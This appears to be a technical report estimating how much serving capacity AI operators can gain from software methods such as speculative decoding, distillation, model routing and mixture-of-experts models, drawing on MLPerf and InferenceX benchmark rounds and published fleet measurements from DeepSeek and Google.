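The best evidence from a working service also concerns speed. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drafter that DeepSeek deployed for its V4 models. It estimates each guess's chance of acceptance and sends fewer guesses for checking when the chips are busy. At the same total throughput, users received tokens 60 to 85% faster on V4-Flash and 57 to 78% faster on V4-Pro than with DeepSeek's earlier one-token drafts.

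An operator can turn some of that speed into capacity by putting more requests in each batch until replies are as slow as before. This helps most on fast services, where a minimum speed per user keeps batches small. With a minimum of 120 tokens per second on V4-Flash, throughput dropped sharply with the older drafter but stayed high with the newer one from Cheng and colleagues.

Some methods achieve higher speeds by using more chips. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B generates replies almost five times as fast as with ordinary decoding, but the method runs the drafter on separate GPUs. An operator with a fixed number of chips would have to take those GPUs from other work.

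Epoch AI estimates that a threefold gain in decode raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2×, but this assumes that memory bandwidth still limits decode. In its fitted formulas for a GB200 rack, the gain shrinks as the batch grows. Cutting the number of decode steps to a third raises throughput about 2.5× with 870 requests in progress, 1.3× with 4,500 and 1.1× with 10,000. Counting the arithmetic for rejected guesses would roughly cancel the 1.1× gain.

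A shortage of chips would lead operators to run full batches, where drafts help least because waiting requests use the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. For short inputs, operators might have to shorten drafts or stop using them. Longer drafts would still make sense for agents with long contexts, models with too few users to fill a batch, and customers who pay for speed.

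## Experiments on replacing large models with smaller ones

Letting a small model write the whole answer can save much more chip time than speculative decoding, but then no large model corrects its mistakes. The gain therefore depends on how often the small model's answers are good enough.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) explains that the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities or its written answers.

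Suppose a sentence begins "The mouse is very", and the teacher gives "small" 70%, "little" 25% and "tiny" 5%. To match these probabilities, developers adjust the student's weights to minimize:

loss = −Σ *p*(*x*) × log *q*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two agree. At each position in the training text, the student therefore learns from the probabilities of all three words. A written answer contains only one of the words, so the student needs many examples to learn the same proportions. But developers can still train the student on written answers when they can't see the teacher's probabilities, as is often the case with closed models.

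In the usual method, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to reinforcement learning with the teacher supplying the reward. On-policy distillation takes more compute, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found in controlled tests that it isn't always better.

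### What students can learn

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models, called students, trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. R1 has 671 billion weights, and the students have between 1.5 and 70 billion. R1 needed several rounds of reinforcement learning and training on examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To make the 7-billion-weight student, DeepSeek trained an existing Qwen model on 800,000 selected examples, as *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) reports. This kind of training takes little compute, but the students have clear limits. In *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026), the 8-billion-weight student solved about 34% of the problems on AIME 2025, a competition-math test.

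Alibaba used both forms of distillation to train the smaller Qwen3 models. These models first learned from larger models' answers. They then wrote their own answers, and the developers trained them to match the probabilities of a teacher model with 32 or 235 billion weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that this gave better scores than the four-stage training used for the largest models and took a tenth of the GPU hours.

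The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists scores for several of these students when they answer without a separate reasoning stage:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | Competition math (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42.3 | 22.8 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4 | 35.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, later 2025 version | 69.6 | 42.8 | 47.4 |

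The later 4B model beat the original 8B model on all ten tests in the comparison. Better training can make up for at least a halving of size, although the scores don't show whether the 4B model writes longer answers.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found a similar effect in students taught during their initial training, where a teacher with 3.8 billion weights gave better results than one with 8 billion. One reason is that small models can't imitate the long reasoning of large ones. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), small students learn better from short solutions, and even a little long reasoning in the training data can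 make them much worse.

Some student models are too small to learn a task well enough from their teacher. In *Stratos* (2025), students with 1 and 1.5 billion weights missed the target accuracy on math problems, even with a 72-billion-weight teacher. Narrow tasks are easier for students, and *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) cites one that extracts information from biomedical texts better than its much larger teacher. An operator with millions of similar requests can therefore expect more from distillation than one that runs a general chatbot.

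*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled study of distillation, suggests that the method trains good small models more efficiently but doesn't raise the limit on what they can do. The researchers trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. With enough data and computation, ordinary training always matched distillation. Distillation was more efficient only below a certain amount of training, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses.

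### When a student repays its training

Distillation uses chips that could otherwise serve users. If each weight costs two operations per token, the cost formula from Busbridge and colleagues becomes:

operations = 6 × student's weights × training tokens + 2 × teacher's weights × training tokens

The student's term has a 6 because training also calculates how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. For a mixture of experts, only the active weights count, meaning those the model uses for a given token.

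Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active weights generates 1 trillion tokens of text to train a student model with 10 billion active weights. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²³ operations and training the student takes 0.6 × 10²³, for a total of 2.6 × 10²³. Each token the student later processes in place of the teacher saves 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations (2 × 90 billion). The savings therefore equal the operations used to generate the text and train the student after about 1.4 trillion tokens.

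That is little for a large provider. At the 400,000 output tokens per second that Epoch AI's fitted formulas give for Kimi K2.6, one GB200 rack would write 1.4 trillion tokens in six weeks, and a hundred racks would do it in ten hours. Uncached input tokens count too, so the real time would be shorter. The result depends on the assumptions, though:

| Change to the example | Teacher tokens the student must replace |
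|---|---|
| None | 1.4 trillion |
| The teacher's text already exists | 0.33 trillion |
| The student needs twice as many tokens per task | 1.6 trillion |
| The developer must first train the teacher on 10 trillion tokens | 35 trillion |
| An existing small model learns from only 4 billion tokens | 6 billion |

The last row is roughly the scale of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, if they average 5,000 tokens each.

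When the cap on chips is binding, timing also matters. A GB200 rack running at 40% of its peak 8-bit arithmetic speed would need three weeks for 2.6 × 10²³ operations and couldn't serve users during that time, so the shortage would worsen before it eased. The work would probably take more rack time than this, because the teacher is unlikely to reach that speed in decode and developers may have to try several teachers.

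A student with a tenth of the weights may also cut the computation per token by less than a factor of ten. For an uncached input of 128,000 tokens, attention accounts for nearly 90% of Kimi K2.6's prefill arithmetic, and the amount of attention arithmetic depends on the number of layers and attention heads. The student usually has fewer of both, but not ten times fewer.

### Sending only easy requests to small models

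An operator can reserve the large model for hard requests by using a router, a program that estimates from each request whether a small model can handle it. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a day with 80.2 million requests. The router chose between Qwen3-235B on a data-center chip and four models with 4 to 20 billion weights on laptop-class hardware. The small models could correctly answer 80.7% of the requests.

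| Router | Computation saved | Requests served with the same computation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 77% | 4.4× |
| Right 80% of the time | 62% | 2.6× |
| Right 60% of the time | 47% | 1.9× |

The gains in a real service would probably be smaller. In the simulation, every misrouted request goes to the large model, so a bad router wastes computation but never lowers the quality of an answer. This is why the 80% router gets almost exactly 80% of the maximum saving. A real router also sends some hard requests to small models. The user then gets a worse answer or asks again, and repeated requests use up part of the saving.

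The simulation compares routing with sending everything to the large model, so the gain would be smaller for a provider whose customers already use small models for simple work.

Agent sessions are harder to route than single questions. One model can't use another's KV cache, so if a router switches models during a session, the new model has to run prefill on the entire history. If 95% of a 128,000-token input is cached, switching means processing 20 times as many tokens. Choosing one model for the whole session would usually be better, but at the start the router has little information about how hard the task will become.

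If the small models run on users' own computers, the fleet doesn't have to serve the requests they handle. In the simulation, a perfect router would leave the fleet with only 19.3% of the requests. Laptops are becoming more useful for this. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best open model that fits on a high-end MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index within 24 months.

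### Using part of a large model

A mixture-of-experts model can combine some of the advantages of large and small models because it uses only some of its weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token. Before further training for chat and reasoning, it performed about as well as Qwen3-14B, which uses all 14 billion of its weights, while doing less than a quarter as much arithmetic with its weights.

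The mixture-of-experts model takes up more memory, 60 gigabytes at 16 bits compared with 28 for Qwen3-14B, which leaves less room for the KV cache. Its efficiency gain is greatest in prefill, because a large batch in decode still needs nearly all the experts.

The number of active weights is also a poor predictor of how much energy a model uses to answer. Yang and Armour measured the energy that 86 open models used on seven benchmarks. Energy use had a rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.52 with active weights, compared with 0.70 to 0.79 with the number of tokens generated. In an extreme case, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning turned on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a mixture of experts with reasoning turned off, scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

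Operators already have much of this gain. Half of the models that Yang and Armour tested are mixtures of experts, as are Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's recent models. Operators who still run older dense models could gain by switching to mixtures of experts.

### The densing law and the energy measurements

Two studies seem to disagree about how quickly models become more efficient. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability a model packs into its weights:

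density = weights a reference model would need for the same score ÷ weights the model has

A model with 4 billion weights that matches a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months from a later version of the analysis, which used 51 models and covered February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, the number of weights needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year.

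Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per score point among models from July 2024 to August 2026. Their best estimates for three hardware platforms were increases of 7, 18 and 77% a year, but the data for each platform were also consistent with no change. When a developer replaced a model with a new one of the same size, the median change in energy per score point was −3%.

Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. Xiao and colleagues tracked the record at each date, while Yang and Armour fitted a line through all their models. The records in the energy study did improve, with the lowest energy per point 5 to 32 times lower than for the oldest models, depending on the platform. The samples also overlap little in time, since the energy study includes few models from before mid-2025. Its models aren't a random sample of what developers released, either.

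Reasoning explains part of the difference. The densing law covers base models, which haven't been trained for chat or reasoning, and its measure of density is based on a model's weights, not the number of tokens it generates. A model with half the weights that generates four times as many tokens could therefore be rated twice as dense but need more compute to run. In the energy study, turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, for a median gain of 4.5 points.

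The same progress can also look large or small depending on the metric. The later version of Qwen3 4B raised the MMLU-Pro score from 58.0 to 69.6, which is higher than the original 8B model's score and amounts to at least a doubling in density. If each answer took the same energy as before, energy per point would fall by only 17%. Test scores rise slowly with model size, so dividing energy by score hides most of such a gain.

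Developers also tend to use better training to make models more capable rather than smaller. In the energy study, new models without reasoning scored a median of 7.6 points higher than their predecessors of the same size and used about the same amount of energy. An operator who upgrades to the new models can provide better answers but can't serve more users. To serve more users, the operator would have to choose a smaller model that is only as capable as the old one.

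Many operators could probably gain from choosing their models more carefully. Of the 82 combinations of model and reasoning setting in Yang and Armour's main comparison, 61 had an alternative on the same hardware that scored at least as well for less energy. The typical saving was a factor of 2.6 to 4.8, depending on the hardware. If power draw stays about the same, throughput would rise by a similar factor. Some of the saving comes from turning off reasoning, and the whole estimate assumes that models with equal average scores are equally useful.

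Xiao and colleagues' results are less encouraging about shrinking an existing model. They checked models that developers had made by distilling a larger model or removing parts of it, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it came from. They suspect the others hadn't had enough training. This fits Busbridge and colleagues' finding that a small model can do well without a teacher if it trains for long enough.

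### Why equal scores don't mean equal usefulness

Random variation in test scores can hide small differences between models. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs in which one model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 ranged from 60 to 80. Test settings can also change how models rank. Yang and Armour tested four models with different limits on answer length, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last on AIME 2026 with a limit of 32,000 tokens but first with the highest limit.

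Knowledge of rare facts is harder to compress into a smaller model than test scores suggest. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, such as when an institution was founded, on topics from well known to obscure. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, it rose by 0.1 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model has to store a fact like a founding year because it can't work it out from other knowledge, and earlier research found that models can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight.

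In mixtures of experts, the total number of weights predicted factual knowledge better than the number of active weights did. Such a model can therefore store more facts than a conventional model that does the same amount of arithmetic. A small model can retrieve facts instead of storing them, but the retrieved text adds input tokens to every request.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) treats a task as a series of steps that must all succeed. If a large model gets 98% of steps right and a small one 95%, the large model completes a 20-step task 67% of the time and the small one 36%. Real agents can notice and fix some errors, so the gap may be narrower in practice. Gundlach and colleagues expect cheap models to approach the best ones eventually, but in their calculations large models keep their advantage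 longer when tasks have more steps.

The share of questions that small models can handle also depends on the field. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, small models could handle more than 93% of questions in creative fields and the humanities, but only about 60% in technical fields such as architecture and engineering. Those figures count a question as solved if any of more than 20 models got it right. The best single model averaged 71% across the four sets of questions, compared with 89% when the best model was chosen for each question.

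Users who want the best available model gain little from switching to smaller ones, because no smaller model equals it yet. Even at the pace of the densing law, a model with a tenth of the weights would take about a year to match today's best, and by then those users would want a newer one. In Yang and Armour's tests, the highest score always required reasoning, though a model without reasoning always came within five points of it using a quarter to a sixth of the energy.

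Users who insist on the best model limit how much the whole fleet can gain from smaller ones. If they account for 70% of its chip time, moving everyone else to a model that needs a fifth of the chip time for the same work lets the fleet serve only 1.3 times as much work. If they account for 20%, the fleet can serve 2.8 times as much.

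## Benchmarks repeated on unchanged hardware

Most of the experiments above changed one method at a time, and their gains overlap too much to multiply. Repeating a benchmark on the same chip with the same model measures the combined effect of the methods. If a GB300 serves 3,000 tokens per second in the fall and 8,000 in the spring, the difference comes from the serving software and its settings.

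Two public benchmarks, MLPerf Inference and InferenceX, have run long enough to show how throughput changes on the same chips. In both, some new chips at least doubled their throughput within months, while one older chip gained nothing.

### How the two benchmarks work

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes MLPerf Inference results about every six months. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, a standard program called the load generator sends requests to the system in a set pattern. In the offline test, all requests are available at once and only throughput counts. In the server test, requests arrive over time and replies must meet latency limits. The interactive test has tighter latency limits.

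For DeepSeek-R1, the server test allows 2 seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one, according to Nvidia's list of results. The interactive test allows 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds. The limits for later tokens correspond to 12.5 and 67 tokens per second per user, so the server test allows much slower replies than Epoch AI's minimum of 35.

Chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests themselves and submit the results. In the main "closed" division, MLCommons fixes the model, the input data and the required accuracy, so companies compete only on systems and software (AIwire, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 must keep 99% of its 16-bit score. A submitter can meet that requirement with fewer bits, so a gain between rounds may come partly from quantization. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the suite as peer-reviewed.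 MLCommons also links to each submitter's code and logs any results it later changes or invalidates.

SemiAnalysis launched InferenceX in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes nightly tests on hundreds of chips with three kinds of request: about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out for chat, 1,000 in and 8,000 out for reasoning, and 8,000 in and 1,000 out for summaries. The text is random, so the chips can't reuse any KV cache. Each test keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, and SemiAnalysis varies that number between tests to plot throughput against speed per user.

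SemiAnalysis runs these tests itself, but Nvidia and AMD supply the settings. Before the launch, Nvidia's setup included a warm-up phase, which AMD hadn't realized was allowed. SemiAnalysis then banned warm-ups and made the test longer.

### From 2.77× to 9%

The GB300 first appeared in MLPerf in September 2025, in round v5.1. That was less than half a year after its debut at an Nvidia conference, according to Salvator, in *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sets the Bar in New MLPerf Inference Benchmark*. In April 2026, Nvidia compared those results with the new ones from round v6.0:

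| Model and test | Tokens per second per chip, September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

Nvidia labels both columns GB300 NVL72, the name of a 72-chip rack, but the 8,064 figure comes from an eight-chip test. *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*, from Nebius, the cloud company that ran the test, lists 64,510 tokens per second for eight chips and 575,580 for a full rack. MLCommons verified both results. The full rack delivered 7,994 tokens per second per chip, still a 2.75× gain, so the change in system size hardly matters. In the offline test, Nebius' full rack gained 1.60×.

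CoreWeave, another cloud company, reports only a 2× gain for its GB300s in the server test of the same round. If both companies used the same baseline, Nebius got over a third more from the same chips.

Much of the 2.77× gain came from improving on weak initial performance under the server test's latency limits. In September 2025, meeting those limits cut the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 to half its offline level. By April, the loss was only 18%. Nvidia attributes the improvement to faster code for individual calculations, fewer separate calculations, and a more even division of input processing among the chips.

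The gain was much smaller on the B200, a chip from the previous generation. Lambda, also a cloud company, reached 160,403 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s in the offline test, 9% more than the server maker Lenovo in the previous round. The figure in Nvidia's list of v5.1 records is 18,370 tokens per second per chip, or 146,960 for eight, which confirms the 9%. MLCommons verified Lambda's and Lenovo's results. Lambda attributes the gain to newer versions of TensorRT-LLM and of CUDA, Nvidia's basic software for its chips.

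The 9% gain was Lambda's best result. Compared with the v5.1 records, Lambda gained about 1% in the server test and 5% in the interactive test, though those records may come from a different chip.

The gap between 2.77× and 9% doesn't prove that software gains shrink as a chip ages, because the two models also differ. DeepSeek-R1 is a large mixture of experts that operators spread over several chips, which leaves a lot of coordination to improve. Llama 3.1 8B fits on a single chip, and Lambda ran a separate copy on each. Llama 3.1 405B is more informative, since it was almost two years old in April and still gained 1.2 to 1.5× on the new chip.

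### The next round

MLCommons published round v6.1 in September 2026. The table compares that round's results with April's for the same model and number of chips. Nvidia submitted both results for 288 chips. The rest came from Nebius in April and CoreWeave in September.

| Chips | Model and test | Tokens per second, April | September | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 GB300s | DeepSeek-R1, server | 1,555,110 | 2,028,030 | 1.30× |
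| 288 GB300s | DeepSeek-R1, offline | 2,494,310 | 2,705,130 | 1.08× |
| 72 GB300s | gpt-oss-120b, server | 1,096,770 | 1,160,490 | 1.06× |
| 72 GB300s | gpt-oss-120b, offline | 1,046,150 | 1,197,710 | 1.14× |
| 8 B200s | DeepSeek-R1, server | 51,693 | 56,121 | 1.09× |
| 8 B200s | DeepSeek-R1, offline | 58,582 | 58,913 | 1.01× |
| 8 B200s | gpt-oss-120b, server | 87,444 | 90,205 | 1.03× |
| 8 B200s | gpt-oss-120b, offline | 85,921 | 91,487 | 1.06× |

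Even the largest gain in the table, 1.30×, partly reflects Nvidia catching up with Nebius. In the server test in April, Nvidia's 288 chips averaged 5,400 tokens per second each, while Nebius got 7,994 per chip from a single rack. By September, Nvidia had reached 7,042. In the offline test, Nvidia's September result of 9,393 tokens per second per chip was almost the same as the 9,360 Nebius had reached in April. Most of the software gain for DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300 therefore seems to have come in the first half-year after the chip's MLPerf debut.

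Models new to the benchmark don't always gain much. MLCommons added gpt-oss-120b in April, and by September its throughput had risen by at most 14%. In the interactive tests, which were also new in April, DeepSeek-R1 gained 4% and gpt-oss-120b lost 1%, assuming the April results came from full racks like those in September. By April, engineers had already spent months tuning the GB300 for another mixture-of-experts model, and some of that work probably carried over.

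Other combinations still had room to improve. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* puts the largest software gain between the April and September rounds at 1.6×.

### New and old chips in InferenceX

InferenceX shows changes over shorter periods and includes older chips. Patel and colleagues reported these changes up to February 2026:

| Chip | Model and software | Period | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
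| H200 | DeepSeek-R1, TensorRT-LLM | 4 months | None |
| B200 | DeepSeek-R1, SGLang | 4 months | Up to 2× at some speeds per user |
| GB200 | DeepSeek-R1, TensorRT-LLM, separate prefill chips | Just over 1 month | 1.2× at the peak |
| MI355X | DeepSeek-R1 in FP4, SGLang | Under 2 months | Up to 2× |
| MI300X, MI325X | gpt-oss-120b, vLLM | 4 months | Marginal |

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022 and also includes the H100. Patel and colleagues explain that the H200's software was good from the start and had already brought the chip close to its theoretical peak on this workload.

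Flat results can also mean that engineers have stopped improving the software for a chip. AMD's MI300X and MI325X are older than the MI355X and gained little, but nobody showed that they were near their limits. The MI325X may have lost some speed when SemiAnalysis switched from AMD's own version of the software to the official one, which seems to have lacked some of AMD's improvements.

Software can also mature at different speeds on the same chip. The H200 gained nothing with TensorRT-LLM, but Hopper chips improved steadily on gpt-oss-120b between two versions of vLLM. How much more an operator can gain therefore depends on the chip, model and serving program together. doubleAI's threefold gain over vLLM on B200s suggests that large gains can remain even on a chip that has been on the market for a while.

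### Coding agents

Until August 2026, InferenceX tested only single exchanges of fixed length. That month, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens. These sessions include many turns, tool calls and bursts of requests from subagents. Quilici and colleagues argue that the fixed-length tests misrepresent current traffic.

This makes a large difference to capacity estimates for Kimi K2.6. The median AgentX request has about 142,000 input tokens, so with 95% in the cache, the chip has about 7,100 left to process, slightly fewer than the 8,000 in the summary test. But under Epoch AI's formulas, each request needs six to seven times as much prefill arithmetic as one in the summary test, because every new token attends to the whole session. Its KV cache takes up about 5 gigabytes instead of 0.28, or 18 times as much memory. An operator who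 plans capacity with the summary test will therefore greatly overestimate how many agents a rack can serve. Counting all 142,000 tokens as new would lead to an underestimate, since processing them all would take about 11 times as much arithmetic as processing the last 7,100. The factor is 11 rather than 20, the ratio of the token counts, because earlier tokens have less text to attend to.

The ranking of chips changes too. It already depended on speed in the fixed-length tests, where a GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user but had nearly no advantage at 130. With agents, memory and the links between chips matter more, which favors recent racks over older machines, as in Epoch AI's comparison of the GB300 and the H100. AgentX had no clear overall winner. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips did very well on many leading models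 and AMD's on some, and Faisal reports that Amazon's Trainium3 beat the GB300 on cost.

Software that had matured on short exchanges still needed work for agents. In AgentX's first months, developers used it to guide more than 70 improvements to vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and related programs. Quilici and colleagues say most of these improvements should also help real services.

Results from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark from MLCommons that tests agents' sessions through a live interface, suggest that a lot of room remains. In its sessions, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. Nvidia (2026) reports results for the model Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user:

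| System | Requests in progress | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 GB300s | 48 | 2,210 | 46 |
| 32 Vera Rubin chips | 1,024 | 41,414 | 1,294 |

Nvidia highlights Vera Rubin's gain of more than 10× per kilowatt over the GB300, but the gain per chip is 28×. In MLPerf Inference v6.1, Vera Rubin's largest advantage over the GB300 was 3.7×. Better hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 28× gain, so the GB300 result probably reflects immature software or a poor setup, and GB300 owners may be able to close part of the gap. The Vera Rubin result is provisional until MLCommons verifies it.

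### How far the results apply to working fleets

Submitters tune their systems for a known model and a known set of requests, but a working fleet serves many models to users whose behavior changes during the day. InferenceX keeps the number of requests constant throughout the test. Higher peak throughput doesn't help a fleet that is half idle at night do more work during those hours. Benchmark throughput is therefore a poor estimate of what a fleet delivers, but the gain between two rounds may carry over better if the operator installs the same software.

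Large AI companies also write some of their own serving software. They may have made the improvements behind the 2.77× gain before those improvements appeared in the public programs, or they may use chips that neither benchmark covers well. Google didn't submit its TPUs to the April round, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

Companies also choose which results to submit and advertise. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel each used different models, tests and system sizes to highlight their strengths. In September, the top DeepSeek-R1 result came from a cluster of 512 AMD chips (HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026), so it doesn't show that each chip was faster. An advertised gain of "up to" some factor is the largest of many. The median of the eight gains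 from April to September in the table above is only about 1.07×.

### If the stock stopped growing

At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Emberson reports, about 70% of capacity is less than a year old when the stock of chips stops growing, leaving aside retired chips. Some of those newer chips use older designs with mature software, so 70% is an upper limit on the share that can still benefit from the large early gains.

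Suppose that this whole share gained 1.5×, as Llama 3.1 405B did on the GB300 in the server test, and the rest gained 1.05×. The fleet could then serve nearly 1.4 times as much. Judging by DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300, most of that gain might arrive within a year. After that, there would be no new chip designs to bring another period of large gains, and gains of a few percent per round would be more typical on the models already in use.

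New models and new kinds of traffic would still bring large software gains, but part of each gain only recovers throughput that the provider lost by switching to a model or kind of traffic the software didn't yet handle well. If a cap prevents a provider from adding chips, and it replaces its main model every few months, it might serve more users by keeping each model longer, though those users would get an older model.

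## Measurements and surveys of working fleets

Benchmarks don't show how much of the time chips in working fleets sit idle. A few operators have published measurements of their own services, and the claim that 95% of enterprise GPU capacity sits idle is based on a survey of cloud customers. The gains these sources imply range from about 1.2× for a busy fleet to more than 5× for chips that serve rarely used models.

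### What "utilization" can mean

"Utilization" can mean the share of an operator's chips that are allocated to jobs, the share of time they are busy, the share of their memory bandwidth in use, or the share of their peak arithmetic throughput in use. The same chips can score very differently on each measure.

Suppose a company reserves a Hopper chip for a model with 30 billion weights stored in 8 bits. Well-tuned software can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second on such a chip and perform about 1,350 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to notes published with DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a 2025 description of how the company serves its models. Reading the weights then takes 10 milliseconds per decode step. With 16 users, the arithmetic takes 0.7 milliseconds. If requests arrive only 12 hours a day, the chip scores as follows, leaving aside the KV cache:

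| Measure | During the 12 busy hours | Over the whole day |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated | 100% | 100% |
| Time busy | 100% | 50% |
| Memory bandwidth used | 100% | 50% |
| Arithmetic used | 7% | Under 4% |

With 160 users instead of 16, the arithmetic would take 7 milliseconds and the step would still take 10. The chip would serve ten times as many users, but the first three rows of the table would stay the same. An operator who sees "100% busy" on a monitor therefore can't tell whether the chip could serve more users.

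Memory bandwidth may run out before arithmetic does, so the low arithmetic figure also doesn't mean that 93% of the chip is available. For a DeepSeek model with 64 requests in progress, *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that bandwidth runs out first even on Nvidia's H20, which has only an eighth as much arithmetic per unit of bandwidth as the H100.

An Nvidia test of GPU sharing uses a fifth definition, the percentage of a chip's memory that is in use. If the chip in the example has 80 gigabytes, it would score at least 38% all night, because the weights stay in memory even when nobody is using them.

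### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published figures for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. It was serving its V3 and R1 models on nodes of eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Nodes in use at the peak | 278 |
| Nodes in use on average | 226.75 |
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens found in the cache | 342 billion (56.3%) |
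| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Input tokens per second per prefill node, including cached ones | 73,700 |
| Output tokens per second per decode node | 14,800 |
| Speed per user | 20 to 22 tokens per second |

Dividing the day's tokens by the throughput per node gives about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode, or 227 in all, which matches the average number in use. The throughput figures must therefore be averages over all the time that the nodes were assigned to inference, including quiet moments, which makes them more informative about a working fleet than a benchmark's peak.

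DeepSeek was also running very large batches. The fleet generated 1.94 million tokens per second, at 21 tokens per second per user, so it was working on about 93,000 replies at once, or 88 per decode chip. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over groups of 144 decode chips, and each group handled nearly 13,000 replies at once. Each layer sends a token to 8 of its 256 experts, so an expert received about 400 tokens per step on average.

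Even so, each decode chip performed only about 137 trillion operations per second to apply the model's 37 billion active weights, a tenth of the speed that DeepSeek's software can reach. That figure excludes attention, which can take more arithmetic than applying the weights in a model with a compressed cache.

By early 2025, DeepSeek was already using 8-bit arithmetic, separate prefill chips, a cache on disk and large batches. Its replies were also slower than Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second. Such an operator has little to gain from the older batching and scheduling methods.

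The cache left room for improvement. *Improving Hit Ratios in LLM Serving* (2026) cites reported hit rates of about 95% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 91% for V4-Flash. If the 2025 fleet had found 95% of its input in the cache, and prefill work had fallen in proportion, it would have needed 11 prefill nodes instead of 95. The whole fleet could then have served about 1.6 times as much. But agents probably account for much of the higher hit rate, so better caching alone would have saved less than this on the 2025 traffic.

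DeepSeek moved nodes from inference to research and training at night, when traffic was lower. On average, inference used 82% of its peak number of nodes. Filling the other 18% with requests would have let the same nodes serve 1.23 times as much, but DeepSeek would have lost that node time for research and training.

### Google's energy per prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured power at the machines across the fleet that serves Google's Gemini app. They report that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 58% of the energy, their host machines' processors and memory 25%, idle machines 10%, and cooling and other overhead 8%.

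Idle machines account for a larger share of time than of energy, because a machine draws less power when it has nothing to do. Google doesn't say how much less, but the possibilities are easy to work out:

| Power of an idle machine, relative to a busy one | Idle share of machine time | Gain if no machine were ever idle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 1.12× |
| 50% | 19% | 1.24× |
| 30% | 29% | 1.40× |

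Google deliberately keeps some machines idle to handle surges in traffic and failures elsewhere, so it can't use all of this idle time without making the service less reliable.

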